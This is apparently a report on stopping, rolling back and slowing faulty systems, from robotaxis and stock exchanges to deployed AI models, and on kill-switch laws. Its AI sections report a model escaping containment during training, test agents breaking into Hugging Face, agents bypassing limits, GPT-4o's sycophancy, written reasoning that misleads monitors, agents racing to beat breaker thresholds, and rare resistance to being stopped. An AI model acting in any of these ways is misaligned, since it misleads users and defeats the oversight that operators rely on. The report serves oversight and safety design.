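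Holding back work can speed it up. Suppose 20,000 machines request leases at once, the system can complete 100 a second, and each request times out after 60 seconds. If the system divides its capacity equally among them, each request would take 200 seconds, so they all time out. If engineers admit 5,000 at a time, each group finishes in 50 seconds and all 20,000 machines have leases after 200 seconds.

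Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in public incident reports. Such failures accounted for at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Large failures are more likely to be reported publicly, so metastable failures probably make up a much smaller share of all faults. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) note that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms deal with most failures. They propose using queueing models and simulations to find the conditions in which a service is vulnerable to the rest.

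The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) considers the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, the root cause. This fits the AWS case, where repairing the database did not end the overload. He also thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of the idea, since specialists in control systems and health care know similar problems well.

### Stopping in the wrong state

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses outside reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and came to a stop in under two seconds. It stayed still for a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

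Pulling over was a safety function meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. It treated the crash as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic might have been sensible.

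The woman trapped under the car caused one wheel to slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without this response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Nobody had designed the slip detector to find a person, but it helped because it did not depend on the mistaken interpretation of the crash.

Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. Ten seconds would probably have been enough here. Waiting blocks a lane, and he suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to prefer moving the car.

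Waymo's driverless taxis wait when they need confirmation from remote staff. This caused trouble on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

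Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and in over 96 percent of them the car drove on by itself. But SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that cars blocked crews responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

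One car waiting at a junction does little harm, but waiting may not be a safe state when hundreds of cars do it in the same streets. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut. A Waymo director says that cars there then don't need to ask for help at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This avoids the queue of requests by removing a check, so marking the wrong area could remove that check from every car there at once. Waymo had both measures in place within six weeks, but that doesn't show how they would perform in another large power cut.

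### A wrong threshold

The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) runs a data service that calculates price bands for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange and publishes them to the whole market. On 3 June 2024 the service published faulty bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m., which halted trading in as many as 40 securities. A new software release may have caused the fault, according to the CTA's statement in The Stack (2024). The CTA recovered by switching to its backup data centre, which still ran the previous version. If it had updated both sites at once, it would have had no earlier version to switch to.

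Shares in Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway were affected most. Galik (2024), in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, describes the day from the perspective of a broker whose customers lost money. Class A shares dropped from about $622,000 to $185 within seconds, and the exchange halted trading for almost two hours. During the halt, $185 was still shown as the latest price. Many small investors placed orders to buy at whatever price was available, apparently expecting to pay about $185.

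When trading resumed, these orders pushed the price to $648,000 and, 98 seconds later, to almost $742,000. It closed at $631,110, so anyone who bought at the peak was down about $111,000 a share. The price bands were correct but gave little protection. The reference price for this share's 10 percent band was the average of the few trades since reopening, so the band rose with the price.

Traders learned nothing useful while they waited, because the displayed price was false. Galik argues that the exchange should have cancelled the false trades before reopening, since many buyers might then have withdrawn.

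The exchange later cancelled the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30, as Fortune (2024) reports. It refused to cancel the overpriced ones because they were within the published bands. The finance professor James Angel, in a post that Markets Media reproduced, raised the problem that no one can cancel a halt afterwards. The trader Joe Saluzzi, quoted on the same page, objected that wrong bands alone could not explain trades at such low prices.

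Galik, a broker, proposes narrower bands for very expensive shares, more power to cancel trades, and a reference price that gives weight to the last orderly price for five to ten minutes after a faulty halt. These proposals have not been tested. The third would have addressed the rise most directly, but it would hold the price back after a halt for real news.

### Reduced service and ordered restart

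A system can often do less instead of stopping. When AWS was short of servers on 20 October, it slowed background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs, to save capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. Errors ended once enough capacity had returned, and AWS cleared the delayed jobs by 2:15 p.m. This worked because the jobs could wait. Waymo's four-way-stop rule is also a form of reduced service. It got cars through thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out, before and during the backlog.

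Power plants can do the equivalent by adjusting how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes, which helps correct a disturbance before it triggers disconnection. The Iberian panel recommends this, along with automatic control of the equipment that operators had to switch by hand. Its simulations support having more reactive power available, but the full set of changes has not yet been tested in a similar event.

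Restarting everything together can cause a second failure, as it did at Google in June 2025. Restarting in order helped AWS recover the leases in 2025, and it had also helped in an earlier outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how engineers held back requests to an overloaded internal service, made changes to it, and then readmitted requests, storage servers and normal customer traffic. NERC recommends agreeing in advance how fast data centres may return to the grid. A sudden return of 1,260 megawatts would be as abrupt as the loss. The reconnection in 2024 caused no significant trouble, so the case for this recommendation depends on what larger loads might do.

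Waymo sent its cars back to their depots in waves. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If staff handled each request separately, in order of arrival, they could give a car permission to move while another car was still blocking it.

The order of restarting matters most after a blackout, because many power stations need electricity to start. Engineers in Spain tried to build small working grids around stations that can start without outside power. Several attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalucía, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day. The panel's voluntary recommendations include realistic start-up tests every three years and rules for when small solar plants may reconnect,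 because reconnecting them without coordination can black out a newly restored area.

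## Case reports: stopping, rolling back and slowing deployed AI

A language model can get worse while still returning a fluent answer to every request, which makes the fault harder to notice than a blackout or a crashed server. The error count does not rise, so operators have to find the problem by checking the quality of the answers or through complaints. Rolling back is then fairly easy, because the earlier version still exists and no customer's machine needs repair.

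### Releases that passed their checks

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI described the sequence of events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24 to 25 April | Released the update to users |
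| Until 27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded that something was wrong |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of skill and safety, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small group of users. The test results were good, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model based on the test results and the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery, because people sometimes reward a model for agreeing with them.

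A longer or larger trial would probably not have helped, because flattery may well have improved one of the measurements, and more data would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. The company said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, which in effect gives the experts a manual stop.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that overlapped for weeks that summer and lowered the quality of Claude's answers.

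| Fault | Began | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Hit 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix released from 4 September, and in place on Anthropic's own services by 16 September |
| Wrong server setting | 25 August | Put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and obvious errors into code | Rolled back on 2 September |
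| New code that exposed a compiler bug | Late August | Sometimes dropped the most likely next word from the model's choices | Rolled back on 4 September for the Haiku 3.5 model and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic had tested its changes on benchmarks and released them to small groups first. The benchmarks were too noisy to show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they struggled to examine the answers people complained about. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the first fault much worse. Complaints rose, but staff didn't connect them to that change straight away.

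A fault like the first one can be hard to see in overall satisfaction ratings, as a rough calculation shows. If users are happy with 95 percent of normal answers and 75 percent of answers from the wrong servers, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests lowers overall satisfaction by only 0.16 percentage points. Reliably detecting a drop that small takes about 290,000 rated answers before the change and as many after it. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 50 ratings from each, but someone has to think of splitting the ratings by server, which is easy once the fault is known.

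In both companies' cases, recognising the fault took longer than starting the rollback. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and one to restore the old model. Anthropic reversed the wrong server setting eight days after introducing it. Only the routing fault was slow to repair after diagnosis, because Anthropic had to correct it on several platforms instead of reloading an old version. A rollback changes only future answers, so anyone who had already copied faulty code into a program or acted on flattering advice still faced the consequences.

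### Pausing by default

An automatic shutdown can also fail after monitoring has detected the problem. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI monitor raised an alert about a model in training within 15 minutes on 20 September 2026, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Instant detection would have shortened the total of roughly 168 minutes by at most 15.

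OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a monitoring system that raises a highest-priority alert when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

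Under the opposite default, staff would have to show that something was wrong before they could stop the run. The two rules differ only when the evidence is ambiguous or nobody responds to the page. In those cases, a default of continuing would leave a possibly dangerous run going for as long as the doubt lasted.

The default also matters when alerts pile up. If investigations take 20 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, as in the simplest queueing model, about 22 percent of alerts are still unresolved after half an hour, even with no wait. If the investigators are busy half the time, waiting raises the average to 40 minutes, and about 47 percent of alerts miss the half-hour deadline. Under OpenAI's rule, too many alerts stop the work instead of switching off the check, which is safer but gives everyone a strong reason to reduce false alarms.

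Software can still do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, so the two steps together can take an hour, not counting the time before detection. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions in an hour, and a hundred such agents take 72,000.

OpenAI could pause first and investigate afterwards. Suppose a training run costs $20,000 an hour whether or not it is making progress. Pausing it for a 30-minute investigation wastes $10,000 if the alarm is false. With 99 false alarms for every true one, pausing first costs $990,000 per true alarm, so it is worthwhile only if another half hour of activity would do about $1 million of damage. That much damage is quite plausible if the run can reach outside systems, but probably not if it is confined to an isolated computer.

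Some of the people who can dismiss an alert are researchers whose own work would stop if the run were paused, which gives them a reason to dismiss it. Requiring two teams to agree before dismissing an alert, while letting any one team pause the run, would counter this pressure. OpenAI doesn't explain in its description how the teams settle a disagreement.

No default helps if the stop command doesn't work. Like a sensor in a chemical plant, a shutdown mechanism that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. If it fails silently once every two years on average, the usual approximation is that it will be broken about a quarter of the time with yearly tests and about 0.5 percent of the time with weekly tests. The tests have to include actually stopping a run, because paging the right people only checks the paging system.

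Alternatively, a run could need a permit that expires every ten minutes unless a separate system renews it. If the link to that system broke, the run would stop, rather than continue because a stop command couldn't reach it. This would cause more unnecessary stops, and if many permits expire together, renewing them can block recovery, as happened with Amazon's server leases in October 2025.

Monitors can also pause work on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI described one that follows a model's full sequence of actions during a long task and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and ask the user to review it, so a false alarm only briefly interrupts one user. OpenAI had earlier paused internal access to the model after failures that its evaluations missed, and it turned those failures into new tests. It found that improved performance on these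 tests led to safer behaviour in use.

OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but research cited by Fortune (2026), including some from Anthropic, found that such reasoning isn't always an accurate guide to what drives the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk. The monitors also check the model's actions, which should make them less dependent on its reasoning.

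### What stopping costs the developer

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, with wide variation between tasks. Detectors that use little computing power check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more. The total therefore depends heavily on how much the detectors pass on. If the detectors used 2 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity, and sent 3 percent of that activity to investigators that used six times the computing power of what they examined, the total would be 20 percent. Making the detectors sensitive enough to send twice as much would raise it to 38 percent, even if no false alarm ever stopped a run.

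In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It reported that new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

It restarted in an order that other operators could copy. Engineers first restored a restricted way to run code, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. Safety and alignment work got priority in the move to the new, better-isolated systems. Smaller training runs came before the largest one, serving as the first stage of a rollout.

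The second pause, in September, covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the improvements made after the first pause were insufficient. That is a fair judgement of the whole system, although the alert came quickly. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming the fix and doing more adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Such a condition is a better basis for restarting than a date, because a two-week pause, for example, may be too long or too short depending on the fault. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training restarted in October, about four weeks after OpenAI announced the pause, with internet access barred.

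### What stopping costs everyone else

Pausing a training run mainly delays its owner, but switching off a released model also stops the work of people who had no part in the fault. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026, after a government order, and later restored them in stages.

The disruption from such a withdrawal depends on what users can fall back on. During the GPT-4o rollback, people went on using ChatGPT with the previous version, so few would have lost much. A company has a bigger problem if it has built its work around one model and let go of the staff who used to do that work.

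A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and uses a model to process them, with enough staff to handle 200 a day. If the model is offline for ten days, 8,000 claims pile up. If it returns at its full capacity of 1,500 a day, it takes another 16 days to clear the backlog without help from staff. If it returns at half capacity at first, the model and staff together can process only 950 claims a day, so the backlog keeps growing during that stage.

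McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a forced shutdown could disrupt organisations around the world and that they need a plan for one, but gives no measured cost. The warning has become more pressing now that US politicians have proposed several bills to require kill switches. A second supplier is the obvious reserve, but the insurer needs to have already tried it on real claims, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. It also gives little protection if the same order covers both suppliers, or if many of the first supplier's customers switch to it on the same day.

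Regulators can make a stop less disruptive by narrowing it. If only one function is dangerous, such as running code, a developer can switch that off and let the model keep answering questions. This works only if the developer has built separate controls in advance. Otherwise it has to either leave the dangerous function running or cut off every user.

### Review steps for AI-assisted code

Some companies have restored delays that automation had removed. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages in its shopping business, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI help. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that AI had not written the faulty code in any of them.

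The newspaper had earlier linked Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to a 13-hour interruption of a cost-tracking service at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Amazon said the cause was an engineer's overly broad permissions, which could have caused the same result with any tool. It nevertheless began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

The two versions point to different remedies. Extra review directly addresses the problem if AI produces more faulty changes than people can catch, but if the tool had more access than it needed, narrower permissions would work better and delay nobody. Review might still catch a dangerous command, though testers reviewing agents' commands in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous ones. Amazon's measures show what a large operator thought necessary after outages, but not how many outages the reviews prevented.

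Senior approval also gets slower as AI helps engineers produce more changes, because waits grow steeply as a reviewer nears full load. A company could limit the delay by reserving senior review for changes to critical systems and for commands that are hard to undo, and sending the rest through automatic tests and a staged rollout.

### Caps on what an agent can do

An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without making any dangerous requests, so developers set limits on money, time or the number of steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets users set a maximum number of turns and a maximum spend when it runs unattended. These caps work like the token bucket, except that many never refill, so the agent stops permanently when it reaches the limit.

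Spending can still overshoot a cap if the program checks the total only after each request. If 50 copies of an agent are running and each request costs up to 40 cents, the bill can exceed the limit by $20. Separate caps for each agent are riskier, so one limit has to cover an agent and all the agents descended from it. If each agent has its own $100 allowance and can start ten more on the same terms, one agent and the ten it starts can spend $1,100, and the next generation can add $10,000.

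The evidence for hard limits comes mostly from trading, including Knight Capital's unenforced limit and Wang and Saxena's simulated market. Neither case shows what limit suits an agent that books travel or edits software. A cap is also set in terms of cost to the owner, which may have little to do with harm.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, offers a way to decide where stronger controls belong. It recommends automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen and either halt the agent or call a person. How reliable the monitor must be depends on the stakes, whether the action can be reversed, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions.

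By these criteria, a loop in an isolated test environment needs little more than a spending cap. A payment or deletion needs a check beforehand, because detecting an error even a second later is too late. Messages also need a check before they are sent, although an operator can often make sending reversible by holding them for a minute. The easiest improvement may therefore be to change the action instead of the monitor, for instance by moving files to a recycle bin and erasing them a week later.

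Partnership on AI recommends controls before an action, during it and across a series of steps. It acknowledges that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm users or miss serious failures. OpenAI's 20 percent figure suggests that the cost can be much lower, at least for a company that runs its own models on a huge scale. The argument that monitoring reduces harm is based on experience in other safety-critical industries, and Partnership on AI calls for more research on how to design and evaluate monitoring for agents.

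### Breakers for networks of agents

Limits on individual agents don't prevent problems that arise from interactions between them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose controls for markets in which many agents buy services from one another. Their main concern is that a network of agents could become much more capable than any of its members. The circuit breakers they describe would be just as useful for ordinary programs passing on a bad price.

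Automatic monitors would watch for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The first response would be local, such as charging more for each transaction or rate-limiting the busiest agents. Further steps would include isolating the agents involved and restricting their resources, and the last would be to pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

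Tiers keep a small fault from stopping everything, but each tier needs time to work before the next one fires. The table uses invented thresholds for a network in which a fault makes traffic grow exponentially.

| Traffic compared with normal | Response | If traffic doubles every 20 seconds | If it doubles every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Slow the busiest agents | After 32 seconds | After 1.6 seconds |
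| 10 times | Isolate the agents involved | After 66 seconds | After 3.3 seconds |
| 30 times | Pause all non-essential activity | After 98 seconds | After 4.9 seconds |

In the slower case, the first measure has about half a minute to contain the fault before the second is triggered. In the faster case, it has less than two seconds. A control that takes five seconds to act would let the fault pass every threshold, so the tiers would behave like a single, late breaker. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some automated overseers may need authority to stop agents faster than people can. They also propose permanent barriers between parts of the market, which don't depend on detection.

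Like traders, agents could rush to finish their transactions before a breaker trips, for example if they learn that fees rise once traffic reaches three times its normal level. Tomašev and colleagues propose withholding details of the monitoring from agents to prevent this, but agents may infer the threshold from repeated halts. A small permanent charge on every transaction would discourage floods of requests without creating a threshold, though it would also make useful work more expensive.

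Competition discourages all of these controls. Safety checks make an agent slower and costlier, so customers may prefer one without them. The proposal is to certify safer agents so that they can charge more, and to require agents to deposit money that they lose if they cause harm. Deposits set a financial penalty for carelessness in advance, but someone must still determine which agent in a long chain was at fault.

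Stopping such a network is also harder than stopping a single program, because an agent may have delegated part of its task to other agents that continue after it halts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every delegated process and to have a safe procedure for resuming if the halt was a mistake. For example, an agent halted after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel needs a record of the payment when it restarts, or it may buy a second ticket.

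The scheme is a design that still needs testing. Its layers would give strong protection if they mostly failed for different reasons, but monitors built on the same model could easily miss the same problems. Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes that start with narrow, controllable uses. A useful early experiment would be to run the same network with and without each tier, feed it the same bad data, measure the harm, and count the legitimate transactions that the breakers blocked.

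## Surveys: how often AI systems are stopped, and what the rules require

Case reports can't show how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to count using 1,400 records from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read each record and noted what stopped the system, whether a stop had been possible, and what was missing if there was no stop. Perez settled their disagreements with rules he had fixed beforehand and decided some cases himself.

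He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Companies decided on 76 of the 241 stops, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were technical stops built into the system, the kind most likely to work at machine speed.

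The 972 cases without a stop unfolded at very different speeds. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, influenced bail and sentencing for years while critics documented its errors. A fast automatic stop might have saved the driver, but the COMPAS case did not require one because there were years in which to intervene.

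### Missing authority and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have used a stop and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Of these, 506 were coded as missing authority, because a way to stop the system existed but nobody had the legal power to require its use. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology. The table breaks down the 632 cases twice, once by type of harm and once by type of system.

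| | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

This coding counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with little supervision, as a self-driving car does. A non-agentic system gives a person an output to act on, or reacts to a momentary condition, as automatic emergency braking does. Non-agentic systems account for 883 of the 1,213 incidents. They don't pursue goals that a stop would interfere with, so nothing would lead them to resist one. Only two incidents in the whole sample involve resistance to being stopped.

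Nothing stopped the system in 728 of the 883 non-agentic incidents. In 467 of them nobody had the authority to stop it, in 71 the technology to stop it was missing, and in 190 a stop was available but nobody used it. A better off switch would have changed little for most of these systems unless someone also had the power and the duty to use it.

That lesson applies to harms that last for weeks or years. No court can act within seconds, so a fast system needs a preset automatic limit. The physical and agentic cases, where the technology was usually missing, are a better guide to fast systems, but there are far fewer of them.

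Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 percent of incidents versus 18 percent for non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because people were more cautious with them or because they were more dangerous. Licensing may be part of the reason, since many of the agentic systems were vehicles and a regulator can suspend a permit, as California did with the driverless-car company Pony.ai in 2021.

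### How reliable the counts are

The database contains only reported incidents, and successful stops are easy to miss. If automatic stops caught 950 of 1,000 dangerous faults before anyone noticed, and only the other 50 reached the database, it would look as if automatic stops never work. The 80 percent figure therefore describes reported harms, and built-in stops could succeed much more often than 32 cases suggest.

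The definition of a stop also raises the figure for incidents with no stop, because the coding rules exclude withdrawing a system after a completed harm. When a security robot bruised a small child at a Californian shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. That makes sense for the injured child, whom the withdrawal couldn't help, but it ignores anyone the withdrawal protected later. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests counts as a stop, even though it came after one of the cars had killed a pedestrian.

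The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Some agreement happens by chance. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For feasibility, κ was 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 41 percent agreement. The models disagreed most often over cases such as an operator that could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. That stop could be counted as available, because the operator had the switch, or as absent, because nobody could make the operator use it.

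The main result holds despite this disagreement. Both models coded 677 incidents identically, 83 percent of them as involving no stop. But the models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the coding of five.

The division between authority and technology is much less secure, because one rule decides many of the cases. It classes harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in authority, on the grounds that victims mainly lack a law requiring platforms to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. Yet according to the same coding scheme, nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 authority cases. If those 249 counted as missing technology, authority's share would fall from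 80 to 41 percent.

The sample is also becoming dated. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, and the records end in May 2026, before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

### What developers disclose about stopping agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers publish about 30 widely used agents. It describes the agents as of 31 December 2025 and appears to be the latest edition.

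Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents ran autonomously but had no documented way to do so. Perez cites the index as showing that developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features, which is too harsh given the twenty agents with documented stop options.

On some business platforms, operators can stop an agent only by halting every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment. An operator who suspects one agent of corrupting customer records may hesitate to stop it if that would also shut down the agents that handle orders. Some agents are also hard to correct during a task without stopping them, including Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent.

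Staufer and colleagues also found that 12 agents had no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a rate limit. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Almost all the agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a model provider that stops serving one family can halt many companies' products at once.

The index records what appears in public documents and some product demonstrations. Nobody tested whether the stops worked, and a company may have controls it doesn't describe. Only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. A documented stop button is weak evidence that a system can be stopped quickly, as the failed automatic shutdown at OpenAI in September 2026 showed.

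### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies written specifically for AI. Seven contain binding stop requirements.

| Law | Who can stop what | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers build in a stop, deployers suspend use, and authorities can order a recall | When the deployer or an authority sees a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020 revision) | Heads of central agencies can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
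| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall a system, and agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A minister can order an operator to end a violation | After an investigation |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct a violation |
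| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers limit or stop the service, and regulators can order them to | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a violation |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider revokes a customer's licence | The customer has altered the system so that it can't label its output |

Only the first three apply to a system that is already running. The rest apply to a service or a customer's right to use a system. The count leaves out rules for particular industries, such as the EU's kill-function rule for trading firms, so it understates how many AI systems must have a way to be stopped. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or release, but not for halting a model already in use.

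Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The provider must build this in, and the deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns the overseer. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority can order anyone to press the button. The timetable in the Act's original text may no longer hold for Article 14, because Auton AI News' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Two Months* (2026) lists shifted AI Act deadlines among that September's news.

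Under Article 60 of Korea's informatization law, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to shut a system down to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown that the system has no means of carrying out. Korea's newer AI law funds research into how to implement the function.

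In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to the announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, so a rate limit would be one option. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures in what the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, which could include a system without goals.

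A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide. As of early October the bill had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law.

### What the rules leave open

Deciding who should stop an agent is difficult because its parts often belong to different companies. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Commands the model has already issued can still run after it is stopped, and cutting off one tool may lead the program to try another. The EU Act specifies whom providers, deployers and authorities must notify, but not the order in which they must act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

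A stop command also has to come from someone authorized to give it. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Most of the evidence for stopping an AI system comes from the companies that would bear the cost of stopping it. The EU AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. The provider writes those instructions, and the deployer usually can't inspect the model. California and New York laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law gives whoever receives the report the power to stop the model. Korea's law has a test of imminent harm that doesn't depend on the company's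 judgement, but it doesn't say how an agency would learn of the harm in time.

None of the seven laws sets a response time based on how fast the system can do damage. The EU requires suspension "without undue delay" and generally gives companies up to 15 days to report a serious incident. California allows a provider 96 hours to revoke a licence. At 200 orders a second, the trading firm's program would send 69 million orders in that time. Perez proposes that the law require a delay before some actions, such as transfers and deletions, become irreversible. For fast systems, this is more promising than speeding up official orders.

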